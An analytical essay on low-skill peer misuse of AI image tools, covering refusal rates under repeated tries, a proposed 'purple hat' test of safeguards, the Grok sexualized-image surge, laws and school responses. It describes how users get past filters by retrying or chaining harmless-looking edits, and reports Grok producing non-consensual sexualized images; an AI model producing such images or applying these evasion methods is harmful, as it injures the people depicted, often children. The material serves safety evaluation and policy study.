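If a model refuses 95 percent of attempts, someone who tries 20 times has a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰). If the product locks the person out after three tries, the chance falls to 14 percent (1 − 0.95³). Raising the refusal rate to 99 percent while still allowing 20 tries leaves a slightly higher chance, 18 percent. A developer that has already reached 95 percent may therefore prevent more misuse by adding a lockout than by improving its filter.

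A lockout limits how many tries each person gets, but not how many a group can make together. If 30 pupils in a year each make three tries at a 95 percent refusal rate, the chance that at least one of the 90 tries succeeds is about 99 percent. It is unlikely that all 30 would try, but a safeguard that almost always stops one pupil may still fail somewhere in a large school system.

Real tries are probably not independent, so an estimate that assumes they are can be too high or too low. Some filters give the same answer to the same request every time, so repeating a refused request achieves nothing. The 95 percent refusal rate may also be an average of very different rates. Suppose half of users make requests that the product always refuses, while the other half face a refusal rate of 90 percent. The average is still 95 percent, but the share of users who succeed within 20 tries is 44 percent,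 not 64.

On the other hand, people learn from refusals. If a user learned enough from each refusal to lower the refusal rate by one percentage point, from 95 percent on the first try to 76 percent on the twentieth, the chance of at least one success within 20 tries would be 96 percent. A company can also watch for a run of refused requests and examine the account.

A single refusal rate cannot show how often people will succeed if they keep trying. A better test would allow repeated attempts and plot the share of people who have succeeded by each one. A curve that flattens early would suggest that the filter stops most people for good, while a curve that keeps rising would suggest that it only delays them.

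In their study of Grok, Fontana and colleagues confirmed 1,526 conversations in which someone asked for sexualized imagery of a real person and got it. Of the 839 users responsible, the 170 who had done so more than once accounted for 56 percent of the cases, and the nine most active averaged about 34 each. The study covers only conversations in which Grok produced an image, so it doesn't show how many requests failed along the way. It does suggest that testers should perform their task more than once, because misusing a product may be slow on the first attempt but quick by the fifth.

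Counting tries also treats each request as a separate attempt at the whole result. Fontana and colleagues found that three-quarters of the abusive conversations combined at least two kinds of edit. An edit may look harmless on its own and become abusive only in combination with the photo and the other edits. A benchmark that graded each request separately could therefore mark every reply as acceptable even though the final picture was plainly abusive.

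A test therefore has to cover the whole conversation and compare the last picture with the original photo. Fontana and colleagues similarly recommend that safeguards take account of the context, the images supplied and the image produced. Such a test is harder to automate than a list of prompts, and the safeguards may slow the product or require the company to keep more of its users' data.

### A protocol with a forbidden hat

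These problems suggest a usability test in which untrained people try to get a product to perform a harmless task that it has been instructed to refuse. Adding a silly hat to a photo of a friend would not work as the task, because an ordinary photo editor would not refuse it.

The developer could instead set a temporary rule in a test copy of its product that no edit may put a purple hat on the person in the photo. It would enforce this rule with the same kinds of filter, warning and lockout that it uses against sexual images.

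1. Researchers recruit adults with no training in programming, photo editing or AI safety. Including plenty of 18- to 20-year-olds would bring the group as close to teenagers as an adult study can get.
2. Each tester receives an ordinary phone, a small budget and a photo of a volunteer who has agreed to the experiment.
3. The tester has 45 minutes to obtain a picture of the volunteer in a purple hat and post it to a private test group. Researchers offer hints only from the prepared list.
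4. The tester uses the whole product as a new customer would, including the sign-up page, payment, filters, lockouts and share button.
5. Two judges who do not know which product made the picture decide whether the volunteer is recognizable and the hat is purple.
6. Each tester also makes ten permitted requests, some of them close to the forbidden one, such as a green hat or a purple scarf.

A fixed time limit makes products comparable and keeps a few stubborn testers from dominating the results. Researchers should also record when each tester gives up, to distinguish those who stop after five minutes from those still trying at the end.

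Step 4 matters because a model can behave differently inside a product. Researchers who send requests directly to a model skip the age check, the price and any filter the company added outside the model. Some assessors already test whole products. Common Sense Media chooses its tests according to a product's purpose, features and context of use, and the dangers it treats most strictly include the sexual exploitation of minors and "synthetic media harm."

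The judges in step 5 have an easier job than researchers who study real abuse, because almost anyone can recognize a purple hat. When three members of Fontana's team independently labeled 200 conversations, they sometimes disagreed about whether a picture was intimate or even showed a real person.

Without step 6, a photo editor that refused every request would look safe because it allowed no misuse, even though it would be useless. Reflection reported figures for both misuse and harmless requests for its Beam model. For a photo editor, the most informative harmless requests would be those that most resemble misuse, such as an adult asking to retouch her own beach photo.

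Wrongful refusals can add up quickly. Suppose an AI photo editor receives a million requests a day, of which 1,000 are abusive. Raising the refusal rate for abusive requests from 95 to 99 percent stops 40 more of them. If the same change raises wrongful refusals from 1 to 2 percent, it also blocks 9,990 more legitimate requests, or about 250 for each additional abusive request stopped. That tradeoff could well be justified to prevent fake nude images of children, but the company and its critics can debate it only if they know how many requests of each kind the change blocks.

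In the same study, the company could estimate how likely a customer who breaks the rules is to be identified, if it didn't tell its abuse team which accounts belong to testers. The share of successful testers whom the team flags within a month and can connect to a real name would be a fair estimate.

The study also needs enough testers. If none of 20 testers succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 14 percent. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is no higher than 1 percent would take about 300 testers without a single success. Testing that many people is expensive, even though each session lasts less than an hour.

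The test does not measure how long it takes to find a nudify tool. Asking volunteers to search for one would expose them to advertisements for abuse and might bring customers to the sites. Trained researchers can do the search themselves and stop before uploading anything, as Gibson and colleagues did. A test of written harassment that uses a letter about an invented colleague needs no special rule, because a careful chatbot might already refuse the request.

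### What the law lets testers do

Testing with a purple hat avoids the greatest legal obstacle, which is that a successful test of an image tool may itself produce CSAM. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025) explains that developers in Britain who create or possess such material can be criminally liable even when testing for safety. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI imagery getting more 'extreme' as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) adds that testers can commit an offense even if they create the imagery inadvertently. Researchers therefore have reason to stop before they learn whether a safeguard works.

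In November 2025, the British government proposed a "technology testing defence" for work on CSAM, extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images (Hanson, 2025, *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*). The minister told the House of Lords that developers and safety organizations faced "significant legal jeopardy from testing" (Parallel Parliament, 2025, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*). Ministers would name authorized testers, who could include AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, according to the press release *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. A group of experts in AI and child safety would help oversee the work.

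The bill became law on April 29, 2026, but it did not give testers immediate permission. The government's factsheet on child sexual abuse material, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), describes the defense as a delegated power, which a minister can use to permit particular organizations to test. Until a minister permits an organization, its staff cannot safely rely on the defense. Only some parts of the law took effect in the first round, on June 29, as the law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) notes. AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* describes the permission as subject to "strict conditions."

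The details matter because the same law, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), creates new offenses. One will cover making or possessing a tool intended for creating child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. It was not among the offenses that took effect in June. Its own defenses cover criminal investigators, the intelligence agencies and the communications regulator, Ofcom, but not university researchers or AI companies, which would need the separate testing defense.

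Another offense, which did take effect in June, covers making or supplying tools for fake intimate images. Defendants can avoid conviction by proving they took all reasonable steps to prevent people from using the tool without the depicted person's consent. Good results in a test of ease of misuse could help a company prove this, which gives developers a legal reason to run one.

In the United States, federal law also bans producing and possessing CSAM. It has a narrow defense for someone who possesses fewer than three images and promptly destroys them or reports them to law enforcement. This might protect a researcher who comes to possess such images by accident, but not one who sets out to measure how often a product makes them. As of 2025, Congress had created no exception for authorized AI testers. Unless that has changed, American developers have to use indirect methods, such as sending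 typed requests to a filter while the image generator is switched off.

Official permission to test models for CSAM would mainly help experts measure capability. It would allow a child-safety charity to find out whether a model can produce such material. For ethical reasons, tests of how easily an ordinary person could misuse a model will need harmless substitute tasks whatever the law permits.

### Objections to measuring ease

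A published ranking of products by ease of misuse could help abusers choose which one to use. The added danger is small for well-known nudify sites, since people already find them with a simple search. It is greater for a mainstream photo editor that few people know can be misused. Researchers can reduce the danger by telling the company first, waiting for it to fix the problem and then publishing only a broad grade. Fontana and colleagues similarly reported types of request only in aggregate and withheld raw conversations, generated images and detailed prompts. For nudify sites, a study could publish averages without naming any site.

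If results were kept completely secret, parents, schools and app stores could not tell which products were safer, and a company with a bad result would face little pressure to improve. For mainstream products, publishing a grade after a delay seems a reasonable compromise.

Someone asking for a purple hat may also not behave like someone making a fake nude image of a classmate. Paid testers may persist longer than a bored teenager would, because they have agreed to spend 45 minutes on the task, or give up sooner than a former partner who wants revenge. They feel no guilt or fear of the police. The filter may also be better or worse at recognizing hats than nudity.

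Researchers can check part of this. The developer could send written requests of both kinds to its filter, with the image generator switched off, and adjust the hat rule until the refusal rates match. After testing several products, researchers could see whether those with the worst results also had the most confirmed abuse per million users. If not, the test would be a poor guide to real misuse. Even a valid test would be better for comparing products, or two versions of the same product, than for predicting the number of victims.

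Developers may also tune their products to the test. To guard against this in AILuminate, MLCommons keeps the official prompts confidential and holds others in reserve. It also hides the details of the models that grade the replies, so that a developer cannot use them as a filter and get a perfect score for a product that isn't perfectly safe. A test with human users is harder to game in one respect, because people will think of requests that are not on any list. But a developer that installs the purple-hat rule itself knows in advance what the test covers, and could take special care to guard against purple hats.

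To limit tuning to the test, an outside body could choose the forbidden object and reveal it only on the morning of the test. The same body could buy ordinary accounts without telling the company and measure everything that does not need a special rule, such as the price, the age check and the number of taps needed to share a picture. Some tuning would be welcome, because a lockout that a company adds to get a better grade will also stop some real abusers.

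## Whether small obstacles stop casual users

A lockout, a fee or an age check prevents misuse only if people give up when they meet it. According to the friction hypothesis, casual users give up even at small obstacles that would not stop a determined attacker. If so, a filter that fails one time in ten could prevent a lot of peer misuse, although it would be nearly useless against someone who has planned an attack for months. The main test so far is the Grok episode of early 2026. Sexualized images became much rarer in Grok's public replies after xAI restricted the feature, but there is no good estimate of how many users took their requests elsewhere.

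Casual users are people who don't want the result very much, and low-skill users may be casual or determined. A teenager acting on a dare is usually both unskilled and casual, while a former partner who wants revenge may be unskilled but very persistent. Boredom can also make people patient, as it did for the young Schneier with his padlock. The hypothesis that small obstacles stop casual users therefore covers only some low-skill actors, and nobody knows how large that share is.

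To test whether small obstacles stop casual users, researchers have to count misuse before and after an obstacle appears, both on the restricted product and on its substitutes. Suppose 1,000 people misuse an app each month, and the number falls to 300 once the app charges a fee. If 100 of the 700 who left switch to another tool, the fee has stopped 600 people, but if 650 switch, it has stopped only 50. If the hypothesis is right, people who misused the app once or twice should also give up sooner than its most active abusers. If occasional users switched tools just as readily, that would be strong evidence against it.

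### The surge on X

Grok has a public account on X, which xAI owns. Anyone could reply to a photo and ask the account to alter it, and the new picture appeared in the same thread. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) gives a timeline of what followed. In August 2025, xAI added a mode for adult content to Grok's website. Users on X increasingly asked the account to undress people, and the requests escalated through December, when xAI introduced image editing.

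On December 31, Elon Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account over the next nine days, about 14 times the 311,762 from the nine days before. Fortune (2026) reported a researcher's estimate that Grok was producing about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour, compared with an average of 79 on five other leading sites.

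Publicity seems to have triggered the surge, although ease of use let it grow to millions of requests. Musk's post told a huge audience that the feature existed and presented this use of it as a joke. People could already use the feature before the post, and it became no simpler that day, so ease alone does not explain the surge.

The best-known estimate of the damage comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit. It took a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok had posted between December 29 and January 8, and used AI to help classify them. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the results. The center classed 12,995 of the images, or 65 percent, as sexualized, and scaled this share up to the roughly 4.6 million images Grok had made in those 11 days:

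12,995 ÷ 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 3.0 million

It also found 101 sexualized images of people who were probably children, which scales up to about 23,000. The larger figure has a sampling error of only about 1 percent either way. The figure for children is based on far fewer images and could reasonably be between 19,000 and 28,000.

The center's definition matters more to its estimate of 3 million than its sampling does. It counted any image of a person in a sexual position, in underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that the center did not examine the original photos or the requests, or determine whether anyone had consented. The 3 million could therefore include pictures that people requested of themselves. Conger and colleagues' more conservative estimate, limited to women, was at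 least 1.8 million. Most of these images were probably made without consent, because AI Forensics found that 95 percent of the posts mentioning Grok were replies to somebody else's post. Neither total is the number of victims, since one woman could appear in many images.

### A fee, then a block

On January 8 and 9, X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying subscribers. On January 14, it announced measures to prevent Grok from undressing real people in images (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). This restriction applied to subscribers too.

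The fee was friction in the strict sense, because anyone willing to pay could continue. It also attached a payment method to each account, which makes misusers easier to identify. According to AI Forensics, verified users made 22 percent of the images before the fee and virtually all of them afterward. If those users had kept making images at the same rate and nobody else had subscribed, the number of images would have fallen by 78 percent. Conger and colleagues report a significant drop but do not give its size.

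AI Forensics also provides the best before-and-after comparison. Around half of the images in its sample from late December showed people in minimal attire, but by January 13 and 14 the share was below 10 percent. A fee would reduce the number of images but not necessarily the sexualized share, unless subscribers wanted different pictures from everyone else. The fall therefore suggests that X had begun to filter requests before it announced the block. Musk had also warned on January 3 that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, and the scandal was widely reported, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the fee, the filter, the warning and the publicity.

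It also cannot show how many people stopped altogether, because the restrictions did not extend to Grok's own app and website. On the day the fee took effect, the app still generated pictures without a subscription, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). AI Forensics analyzed 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity, but it did not trace whether these users had come from X. Anyone who switched to the app or website lost the automatic public reply and had to post the picture separately, so even an incomplete restriction restored a step that the integration with X had removed.

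### What remained in February and March

Fontana and colleagues collected about 2 million public Grok conversations between February 19 and March 27, after both restrictions. Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of them, and the researchers could still retrieve the images for 50,041. An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user seemed to have asked for a sexualized image of a real person and received one. A human annotator reviewed all of these and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05 percent of the 50,041. In 57 of the confirmed conversations, the user claimed to be the person in the photo, and excluding them lowers the share to 2.94 percent.

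It is tempting to conclude that abuse fell from 65 percent to 3 percent. The table shows why that would be a mistake.

| | Center for Countering Digital Hate | AI Forensics | Fontana and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | December 29–January 8 | December 25–January 1, then January 13–14 | February 19–March 27 |
| Unit | Images | Images | Conversations that produced an image |
| What counted | A sexualized person, including anyone in swimwear | A person in minimal attire | An explicit request to sexualize a real person, which Grok fulfilled |
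| Result | 65% | About half, then under 10% | About 3% |

If a woman asked Grok for a picture of herself on a beach, the image could count under the center's definition but not under Fontana and colleagues' stricter one. Had they applied their definition to the images from early January, they would probably have found a rate below 65 percent, but nobody knows how far below. They collected no data from before the restrictions and say they cannot determine whether the rate rose or fell. Their figure is also a rate, whereas the center's 3 million is a total, and a rate of 3 percent may mean much less abuse if users made fewer images.

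The study does show that abuse continued despite the restrictions, with confirmed cases throughout the five weeks and a rate above 6 percent on one day. The 839 users responsible were 4.2 percent of everyone who had requested an image, and four-fifths of these abusers appeared in the data only once. This looks like casual misuse that the fee did not prevent, although a sample that includes only some of a person's requests will make some frequent abusers look like one-time users.

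Repeat users accounted for much of the rest, which suggests that suspending accounts would be a simple further obstacle. X could have prevented 687 of the 1,526 cases (45 percent) by suspending each of the 839 accounts after its first confirmed case, provided that nobody opened a new account.

Private individuals made up 22.7 percent of the targets. This figure is uncertain because the model that sorted targets into public roles agreed with the human annotators only 52 percent of the time. Fontana and colleagues consider the figure conservative, since the model may have labeled some private individuals as content creators, but mistakes in the other direction are also possible. A private individual may also be a stranger whose photo the user happened to see. The Grok episode is therefore a test of casual misuse in general, and we don't know how much of it was peer misuse.

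### The regulators' slower response

French authorities began investigating on January 2. Within two weeks, Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok, and California's attorney general had opened an inquiry. The European Commission ordered X to preserve its documents on Grok and later opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened a case against X under the Online Safety Act on January 12. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) still listed the case as open in mid-October. By then the case had reached the stage where Ofcom decides whether X broke the law, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Ofcom had found that some users who had not verified their age could still see pornography on X. After X changed its systems,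 Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and the handling of complaints.

The European case was also unresolved. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, asked in December whether Europe needs more AI rules or should enforce those it has. X restricted the feature within about two weeks of the surge, long before either case could be decided, so bad publicity and the threat of penalties probably had more effect than actual penalties. Such pressure may not last. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit AI-generated content was still on the platform.

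### Laws against the images and the tools

Some laws target the person who shares an image, and others the company that supplies the tool.

| Law | Main rule | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | Bans publishing intimate images online without consent, including AI fakes; platforms must remove them within 48 hours of a valid request | Criminal ban in force since May 2025; removal duty since May 2026 |
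| British Crime and Policing Act | Bans making or supplying tools for fake intimate images | In force since June 2026 |
| The same act | Bans making or possessing tools intended for creating child sexual abuse images | Enacted in April 2026, but not among the offenses that took effect in June |
| EU ban on AI nudification tools | Bans the tools themselves | In effect since the first week of December 2026 |

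The Take It Down Act covers online publication, so it does not apply to a boy who makes a fake nude and passes his phone around the lunch table, though CSAM law may. Its removal rule matters because platforms have a poor record of removing such images. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2024 audit, from before the act, in which X promptly removed images that researchers had reported as copyright violations but, after three weeks, had removed none of those reported as non-consensual nudity.

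British platforms face a similar duty. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks to put measures in place against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. But the Online Safety Act does not fully cover AI chatbots, as Ofcom (2026) had explained in February. The Digital Services Act has a similar gap. AI Forensics noted that, as of January, it covered X but not Grok's own website and apps.

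AI Forensics also criticizes a European directive on violence against women because it requires countries to punish people who make fake sexual images only if they give "a multitude of end-users" access to them. A group chat of six classmates might not qualify, even though those six may be the people whose opinions matter most to the victim.

Bans on tools fit the friction hypothesis better because they can put an obstacle in the way before the image is made. If a ban leads app stores, search engines and advertisers to drop nudify tools, a determined user will still find one, but a curious 14-year-old might not. The British and European bans are too new for anyone to have measured this effect.

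Victims have also gone to court. In 2026, families in Pennsylvania sued AI companies and a school, and three Tennessee teenagers sued xAI. Such suits can pressure a company with assets and a reputation to protect, but they work less well against an operator that hides its location. One deepfake forum, whose domain records point to Belize, uses several registrars and appears to ignore removal requests.

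The companies that serve such operators are easier to reach. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) recommends stricter regulation of payment processors, sites that host AI models, and file-sharing services. Cutting off a site's card payments creates a real obstacle for a teenager with no cryptocurrency. This can help protect a school even if, as critics often object, the site stays open by switching to cryptocurrency and keeps its most committed customers.

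### Did the American law deter anyone?

*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studied activity on 4chan and two unnamed forums. The House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act on April 28, 2025, and one of the largest deepfake sites shut down a week later. The events were too close together to separate, so the researchers treated them as one shock.

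They used a method called synthetic control to estimate what would have happened without it. They combined other pornographic sections of the same forum into a weighted average that had closely followed the deepfake section before April. Any gap between the two after that was the estimated effect. They then repeated the calculation for each of the other sections to check whether gaps of that size were common.

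Activity rose above the prediction, though it should have fallen short if the law had deterred people. In an average week through September, the deepfake section of the first forum had 737 more posts than predicted, and the AI section of the second had 103 more. The adult request board on 4chan had 3,294 more, about a third of its usual volume. Two other sections of the second forum, for celebrities and for fakes of any kind, showed no significant change.

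The increase may not mean that the law backfired. Part of it could be users moving from the closed site, since these forums were obvious alternatives. On the first forum, activity began to climb in March, before the vote. 4chan was offline for 11 days in April, and it had so few comparison sections that even the clearest possible result would have had a one-in-ten probability of arising by chance.

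The law had also created almost no new obstacles for these users. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no evidence that the forums were taking images down, and their data end eight months before the removal duty began. The study is good evidence that passing a law does not by itself discourage people on these forums, but it does not show what an enforced law would do.

Most forum regulars also don't represent casual users well. On the first forum, the section for fakes allows only images of adults with some degree of fame, so it provides little evidence about classmates. The 4chan board is more relevant. Of the 1,000 opening posts the researchers read there, 86 percent were requests for AI-made sexual images, often of people described as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates. Many of the requesters may have had no skill, but each had found the board, posted a photo and waited for a stranger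 who might never reply. The hypothesis is about boys who would have given up at one of those steps, and they are missing from the data.

Regulars also seem to pay closer attention to the law than teenagers do. *It Takes a Forum* quotes a 4chan user who was working out which fakes British law still allowed. A ban cannot deter the one in five American teenagers who think minors can legally make such images of each other, so publicizing the law might deter them more than making it stricter would.

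### What schools do

Penalties range from the day or two of suspension reported at Westfield to court-imposed probation for the two boys at Lancaster Country Day School. Even a severe penalty does little to deter a boy who expects nobody to report him.

Fewer than a quarter of the victims in Thorn's survey had told their school, and some schools have given victims good reason to stay silent. Westfield reportedly announced the girls' names. The Louisiana school expelled a girl for fighting the boy she accused. It may have had to punish fighting, but other girls there could easily have concluded that whoever draws attention to the images is the one who gets into trouble.

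Supporting victims therefore also helps deter offenders. Schools would make reporting easier by naming a staff member to take reports in confidence, helping with removal requests, and promising not to identify victims. Easier reporting would in turn raise the next boy's risk of being caught. Counseling matters for its own sake. In the Lancaster case, the court ordered the boys to contribute to the cost of counseling, but not until more than a year after the images came to light.

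Prevention lessons are popular with companies such as Snap, but no controlled trial seems to have shown that they reduce the number of people who make fake nudes. One reason may be that such a trial would have to be large. If 4 percent of pupils make a fake nude of someone they know and a lesson halves that share, researchers would need about 1,100 pupils in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. They would need more in practice, because pupils at the same school influence one another. If a single school taught the lesson and then had few cases the next year, that would be almost no evidence that the lesson worked. Surveys of attitudes are cheaper, but a pupil can learn that fake nudes are wrong and still make one on a dare.

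### What obstacles cost

Obstacles also affect people who have done nothing wrong. In Fontana and colleagues' sample, about 96 percent of those who asked Grok for an image had no confirmed case of abuse, yet a fee applies to all of them. AI Forensics objects that X "monetized the restriction rather than removing the capability." Locking an account after its first violation would affect far fewer people, but the lock would come only after someone had become a victim.

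A filter strict enough to catch abuse built up from several innocent-looking edits would also block some people who want to try a different outfit in their own photo. Some of the 57 users who said they were the person in the picture were probably telling the truth, but neither the researchers nor Grok could check.

Age checks require adults to prove their age, often by submitting an identity document or a face scan. *It Takes a Forum* warns that such checks, though intended to protect children, have had much broader consequences. The checks also do nothing about misusers who are 18 or older, such as university students and colleagues.

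The most serious drawback is that children are prosecuted. The Lancaster boys faced felony charges for what they did at 14. Prosecution is easier to justify in their case, because their conduct was extensive and did great harm, than in the case of a boy who makes one image on a dare, shows it to nobody and deletes it. The same laws can also apply to a girl who makes a fake nude of herself. Prosecutors can use their discretion in such cases, but a school that must report every image to the police can't decide for itself whether to involve them, and a victim who wants the pictures gone without sending a classmate to court may tell no one.

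## Whether developers should give it higher priority

The case for giving peer misuse a larger place in developers' planning has four premises:

1. Low-skill peer misuse is common.
2. It does serious harm.
3. AI threat modeling gives it too little attention.
4. Leading developers could reduce it.

Therefore, leading developers should include it in their threat models and test for it before release.

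Two separate papers from the same conference defend parts of this argument. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026, *Position*) write that most AI safety frameworks deal inadequately with AI-made child sexual abuse material. Qiwei, Santo and colleagues (2026, *Position*) want AI safety to treat fake intimate images as a core concern and to use threat models in which the attacker knows the victim.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion holds only if this work would do more good than whatever developers would have to give up for it. Much of the serious disagreement is about whether it would.

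### Whether it is common and serious

Surveys support the claim that peer misuse is common, since roughly 1 to 5 percent of American teenagers have made a fake nude of someone they know. The claim does not depend on the more dramatic counts of reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which are inconsistent and don't measure peer misuse specifically. Kale and colleagues report that the center received more than 440,000 reports of AI-made material related to child exploitation in the first half of 2025, compared with 7,000 in 2023–2024, but Kamachee and colleagues give a figure of 67,000 for 2024 alone. The half-year total is about 63 times the earlier figure by the first count and less than seven times by the second. The reports also include material such as grooming guides, which may have nothing to do with classmates.

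Ó Ciardha and colleagues write that AI-made CSAM often depicts real children, and they list seven kinds of harm, including blackmail, exploitation by peers and the normalization of abuse. They are answering people who doubt that the harm is serious when nobody abused or photographed the person shown. An article in Verfassungsblog (2024) similarly argues that fake intimate images violate privacy and dignity in the same or comparable ways as real ones.

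Qiwei and colleagues distinguish harm to viewers from harm to the person shown. A viewer who believes a fake video of a politician has been deceived, and a label saying "made with AI" can correct that. A girl whose classmates are passing around a fake nude of her has suffered an indignity even if they all know it is fake, so a label doesn't undo it. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, reached a similar conclusion about labels. But many teenagers told Thorn that the harm is worse when viewers think the picture is real, so a label might still reduce the harm.

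Teachers' accounts suggest that students who make fake explicit images sometimes intend serious harm. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth* (2026), a review of earlier research, reports that teachers described students using these images to humiliate peers, retaliate after a rejection or pressure someone into meeting demands. These accounts don't show how often each motive occurs, but they make it hard to dismiss the whole category as pranks.

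### The case for putting catastrophe first

Someone can accept that peer misuse is common and serious and still think developers should concentrate on preventing catastrophes. In 2023, *Nature*'s editors urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday "when AI poses risks today." *Big bang, low bar* is partly a reply to them. Its title means that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously.

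A rare event can account for most of the expected harm. A yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 of 10 million deaths amounts to 10,000 expected deaths a year, even though nobody dies in most years. Past incidents are also a poor guide to new capabilities, because records of how people used the chatbots of 2023 cannot show what someone might do with a model that gives expert help with a pathogen.

Li and colleagues put more weight on observed harm. They argue that priorities should depend partly on how often a risk causes harm and whom it affects, and they point out that existing harms can accumulate into more severe ones. They still consider some investment in addressing existential risks essential. A British House of Lords committee took a similar position. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated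 and said they must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers, including child sexual exploitation material, although it could not rule out a catastrophe.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the ranking depends on assumptions. Suppose peer misuse has 500,000 victims a year, and each counts as one point of harm. Suppose also that there is a 1-in-10,000 chance each year that AI helps someone start a pandemic that kills 10 million people, and that each death counts as 100 points. The expected harm per year is:

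- peer misuse = 500,000 × 1 = 500,000 points
- pandemic = 1/10,000 × 10,000,000 × 100 = 100,000 points

If a year's work by a small team could reduce either harm by 1 percent, it would prevent 5,000 points of harm from peer misuse or 1,000 from the pandemic. Each later row of the table changes one starting assumption.

| Assumption | Pandemic harm prevented | Peer misuse prevented | Better use of the team |
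|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 1,000 | 5,000 | Peer misuse |
| The chance of the pandemic is 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 | Pandemic |
| Each death counts as 1,000 points | 10,000 | 5,000 | Pandemic |
| The team can reduce peer misuse by only 0.1 percent | 1,000 | 500 | Pandemic |

Any one of these changes reverses the ranking. Under the other starting assumptions, peer misuse comes first only if the yearly chance of the pandemic is below 1 in 2,000, and nobody can reliably distinguish that risk from one of 1 in 10,000. How to weigh a death against a humiliation is a moral question that more data won't settle. Someone who also counts the future people who would never exist after human extinction will put catastrophe first at almost any probability. Developers can most easily test the assumption in the last row, by introducing a safeguard and measuring how much abuse it prevents.

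Even if preventing catastrophe deserves the most work, it need not get all of it, because the first team to work on a problem usually achieves more than the tenth. Suppose the chance of the pandemic is 1 in 1,000, but a company already has so many people working on it that another team would reduce the risk by only 0.1 percent. That team would prevent 1,000 points of harm by working on the pandemic, or 5,000 by working on peer misuse. In response to those who would focus on existential risks, Kale and colleagues similarly recommend investing in several areas of safety at once, partly because quick progress on child safety may be possible.

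Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may entrench ineffective measures, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave people unprotected. The dilemma is milder for peer misuse because companies can learn from the harm as it occurs.

### Whether fear of catastrophe crowds it out

Frontier safety frameworks set no threshold for peer misuse, but that matters less if other people are working on the problem. Qiwei and colleagues looked for such work among technical papers on defenses against deepfakes. They started with 965 papers from 2020 to 2025, kept the 100 most cited, and removed irrelevant ones. Of the 39 that remained, 34 did not mention fake intimate images, five mentioned them in passing, and none presented a defense designed specifically against them.

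The search method partly explains this result. The search required words such as "detection," "forensics" or "watermark," which favor research on telling real pictures from fake ones, so it might have missed a paper on preventing a model from producing sexual images. The analysis therefore shows that the best-known research on detecting deepfakes has overlooked the people depicted in them, but not that all AI research has.

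Governments may be overlooking similar problems. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) finds that only 36 percent of countries have a framework for AI safety and security, and only 29 countries have implemented measures against AI-related misinformation and violence. It concludes that governments treat AI safety mainly as a technical problem and do too little about harms to people.

Critics often blame such neglect on talk of human extinction. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this explanation on the public in three experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines and short introductions presenting AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Depending on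 the experiment, participants then rated AI's capability to cause various harms, the likelihood of those harms and their impact.

On a five-point scale, the alarming headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause those harms, by 0.18 points. The best evidence of distraction came from the second experiment, in which participants who had read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the number of tests, this result narrowly missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.051). The third experiment, the largest with 4,800 participants, did not reproduce the drop.

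In a University of Zurich press release, Gilardi says the public discourse "shouldn't be 'either-or.'" The experiments are good evidence that a few frightening headlines don't make people stop caring about present harms, but weaker evidence about the effect of years of coverage. They also didn't single out image abuse. Among immediate harms, participants were most concerned about ethical issues, bias, misinformation and job losses.

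The experiments are even weaker evidence about AI companies, because companies must divide limited resources. A person can worry about pandemics and fake nudes at the same time, but an engineer who spends a week testing a model's knowledge of biology cannot spend that week testing a photo editor. Computing time and executives' attention are also limited. To find out whether work on catastrophic risks crowds out work on peer misuse inside a company, researchers would need to know how many people work on each and how those numbers changed after the company adopted its safety framework.

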